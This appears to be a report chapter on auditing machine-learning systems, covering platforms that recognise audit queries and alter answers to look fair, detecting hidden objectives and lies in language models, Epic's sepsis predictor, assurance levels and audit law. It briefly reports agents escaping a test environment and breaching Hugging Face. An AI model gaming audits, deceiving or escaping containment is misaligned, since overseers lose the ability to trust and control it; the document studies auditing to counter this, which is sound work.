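Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study platforms that recognise an auditor's queries and change their answers to look fair. In their method, the auditor collects examples with known correct answers and flags the platform if it gets too many wrong.

Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 test applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another. The bank can hide the difference by changing 100 refusals in the second group to approvals. If the original model is wrong about 15% of the 1,000 applicants and all 100 refusals were right, the error rate rises to 25%, and an auditor with a limit of 20% would notice. But if the bank changes 100 borderline refusals, half of which were mistaken, the error rate stays at 15% and the bank passes.

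Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they raised the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000, the difference a platform could hide fell towards zero for an easy task, recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling. In the other three cases, platforms could still hide some of the difference. The auditor's examples must also stay private, because a platform that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. At the complaints office, the auditor could ask a random sample of recent complainants what happened to their cases and compare this with the system's answers for the same cases.

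### How much access helps

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates auditors who train a network to detect a fault. It varies the network's size, its number of queries, and how much of the audited model's internals it can see.

In the first task, the auditor measured the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can be calculated from the model's outputs alone. With a reasonably large audit network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

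The second task was to detect selective answers. A simulated developer reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the answer changed but the model's confidence stayed about the same. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (AUC 0.50), however many queries they had. Giving auditors the model's raw score and hidden layers as well raised the AUC to about 0.69 on average. These auditors had no correct answers of their own to compare with the reported ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose adding that information.

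In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals had an average AUC of 0.90, and those trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92. However, the AUC of a detector with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lies it had not seen in training.

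None of these tasks involved a model that learns from its own outputs, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs or training data. They cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### Auditing a sepsis predictor

In 2018, Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and other company data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis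 prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and that only 12% of the flagged patients had it.

The researchers needed only the scores and the hospital's records, not Epic's code. Most of them worked for the university whose hospital used the model, so they were independent of the developer but not of the operator.

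Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, while Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment, according to the US research institute NHLBI. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise. Access to Epic's code would not have shown which definition was better for patients.

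The first version of Epic's sepsis model had fixed coefficients, so it could not learn from the hospitals that used it. The second version, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trains on each hospital's own records. This could create a feedback loop, because those records may include treatment that the first version's alerts influenced.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another on a 100-point scale, so a hospital can't simply copy another's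 setting. The figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before the result of a blood test that the model needs. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

### When an alert changes the outcome label

The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis if they had signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so it can affect whether the patient counts as a case.

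Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 36 sepsis cases by this definition and the model flags 100 patients, including 12 of the 36. It catches 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts are right. Now suppose the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 20 other flagged patients, whose organ failure has a different cause. These patients now count as cases too. The model appears to catch 32 of 56 cases, or 57%, and 32% of its alerts appear to be right, although it has found no additional patients with sepsis. An auditor who measured accuracy only on outcomes after deployment would record a large improvement.

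Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced doctors' orders and inflated the measured accuracy. The rate of sepsis after deployment did not differ significantly from the historical rate, which is evidence against a large new effect. In the invented example, the rate would have risen by more than half. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from the first version, so comparing the rates could miss an effect that both versions share. During the study, the second version sent alerts while the first ran silently, so any influence of the alerts on the labels would also have favoured the second version when the two were compared.

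The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Doctors who cannot see the scores could instead review a random sample of patient records, including those of patients for whom nobody ordered antibiotics. This would correct many of the labels, though it could not show what would have happened without the alerts.

### Levels of assurance

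*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. Higher levels require more access and give more confidence in the conclusions.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
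| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

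They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

At level 1, an auditor of a learning loop can do little more than query the system. Level 2 adds access to parts of the logs and training materials, and level 3 adds the rest. But the levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has ruled out error and deception by the company. A company that hides nothing may still have no data on an action its system has never tried, and the proposed methods do not include randomised trials. Even a level 4 audit of the complaints system could therefore leave the value of referring unknown.

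Brundage and colleagues also want audits to continue after the first report. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. Each finding would specify the model version and conditions it depends on, and would lapse or return for review if these changed materially.

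Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change, but for a system that retrains, the auditor could set limits in advance. If the complaints office has tested referral shares of up to 20%, the finding could lapse when the share passes 20%, when random referrals stop, or when the office changes how it records the reward. The first condition matters most here, because retraining alone could take the system to the overload at 40%.

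### Cost, confidentiality and independence

These cost estimates are for companies with many models, and Brundage and colleagues call them very uncertain. A small public office could not afford even a level 1 audit at these prices, but an audit of one predictor can be much narrower, as the Michigan study was.

Companies also object that access exposes trade secrets and personal data. Even ordinary queries can help a competitor copy a model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any test on a model but cannot copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. Software exists that lets auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but trials of it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not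 in production.

*P2NIA* proposes that the platform give the auditor altered or artificial records instead of real ones. The platform adds enough random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect what it releases, a guarantee called differential privacy. The auditor can use these records to measure differences between groups, because the method deliberately preserves the relevant statistics. The records would be less suitable for finding a value error that depends on a rare sequence of decisions, which they might not reproduce. The auditor also has to trust the platform to generate them honestly.

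It is harder for an auditor to be independent when the company being audited chooses and pays it. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor still hopes for more work from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit, and that the industry find other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from greater demand for such assessments, though this does not make the recommendations wrong.

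More access can also come with less independence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

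### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs, and to complete a conformity assessment before selling a system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the role of notified bodies, independent organisations that EU member states appoint to carry out some of these assessments. But Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring, education and public benefits.

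Article 15 covers retraining loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not prescribe a measurement or require a trial. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. A provider could therefore describe monthly retraining in advance and continue it without another assessment, as long as the system stayed within that description.

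The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their duties under the law, which include assessing risks from their recommendation systems. An auditor could therefore examine a loop in which a platform's forecasts determine which videos people watch, but the law does not specifically require the auditor to test for one.

The United States has no general federal requirement for AI audits. Congress never passed the 2023 Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Verma and colleagues describe as enacted. Goyal and colleagues mention a newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require audits of the leading AI companies.

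New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They don't measure how rejected applicants would have performed, so they cannot detect that a tool undervalues people it never selects. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition of these incidents was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach. A value error that grows slowly through retraining would seldom meet the definition either.

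Evaluators who follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard, disclose conflicts of interest and do not accept payment that depends on the result. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work within the company they assess. These assessors could examine retraining loops if their agreement gave them the training records and let them publish what they found.

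### What to request and what to report

An auditor of a system that learns from its own forecasts or decisions should request:

- For each decision, the case description the system used, the probability of every available action, the forecast and the model version, all saved at the time of the decision.
- The complete outcomes, including late and missing ones, with the rule for recording the reward and the role of the person who enters it.
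- A count of how often the system took each action in each kind of case, including actions it never took.
- Every deployed version with its dates, and the data, filters and code that produced it.
- The list of cases from which the operator withheld forecasts, and any data from before the first deployment.
- For a model that labels its own data, the record of votes on each problem.
- Results of internal tests, including the ones that the developer abandoned.

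The auditor should choose the samples and check the records against an independent source. For example, the number of decisions in the complaints log should match the number of letters the office sent. If the auditor compares 300 random entries with the original files and finds no discrepancies, the discrepancy rate across all entries is probably below 1%. The report should also list any records the operator refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

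For the complaints system, the evidence would support statements such as these:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Queries only | "On 3 March, version 8 closed all 500 of our test complaints." |
| Logs without referrals | "The value of referring is between 0 and 0.9. These records cannot narrow the range." |
| Logs with random referrals | "At a referral rate of 5%, referring returned 0.90. The system had forecast 0.36." |
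| Checkpoints, data and code | "No referral entered the training data for versions 1 to 8." |
| Trial across offices | "Offices that referred every case averaged 0.14 less than offices that closed every case." |
| Random referrals with follow-up calls | "Complainants told us that the office solved 30% of referred problems and 50% of closed ones." |

Each statement also needs its dates, the model versions and, where it rests on a sample, a margin of error. The first statement has a margin of error too, because 500 closures out of 500 are compatible with a referral rate of up to about 0.6% in similar cases. An auditor could not use this evidence to say that "the system's values are accurate" without naming the actions, cases and referral shares tested.
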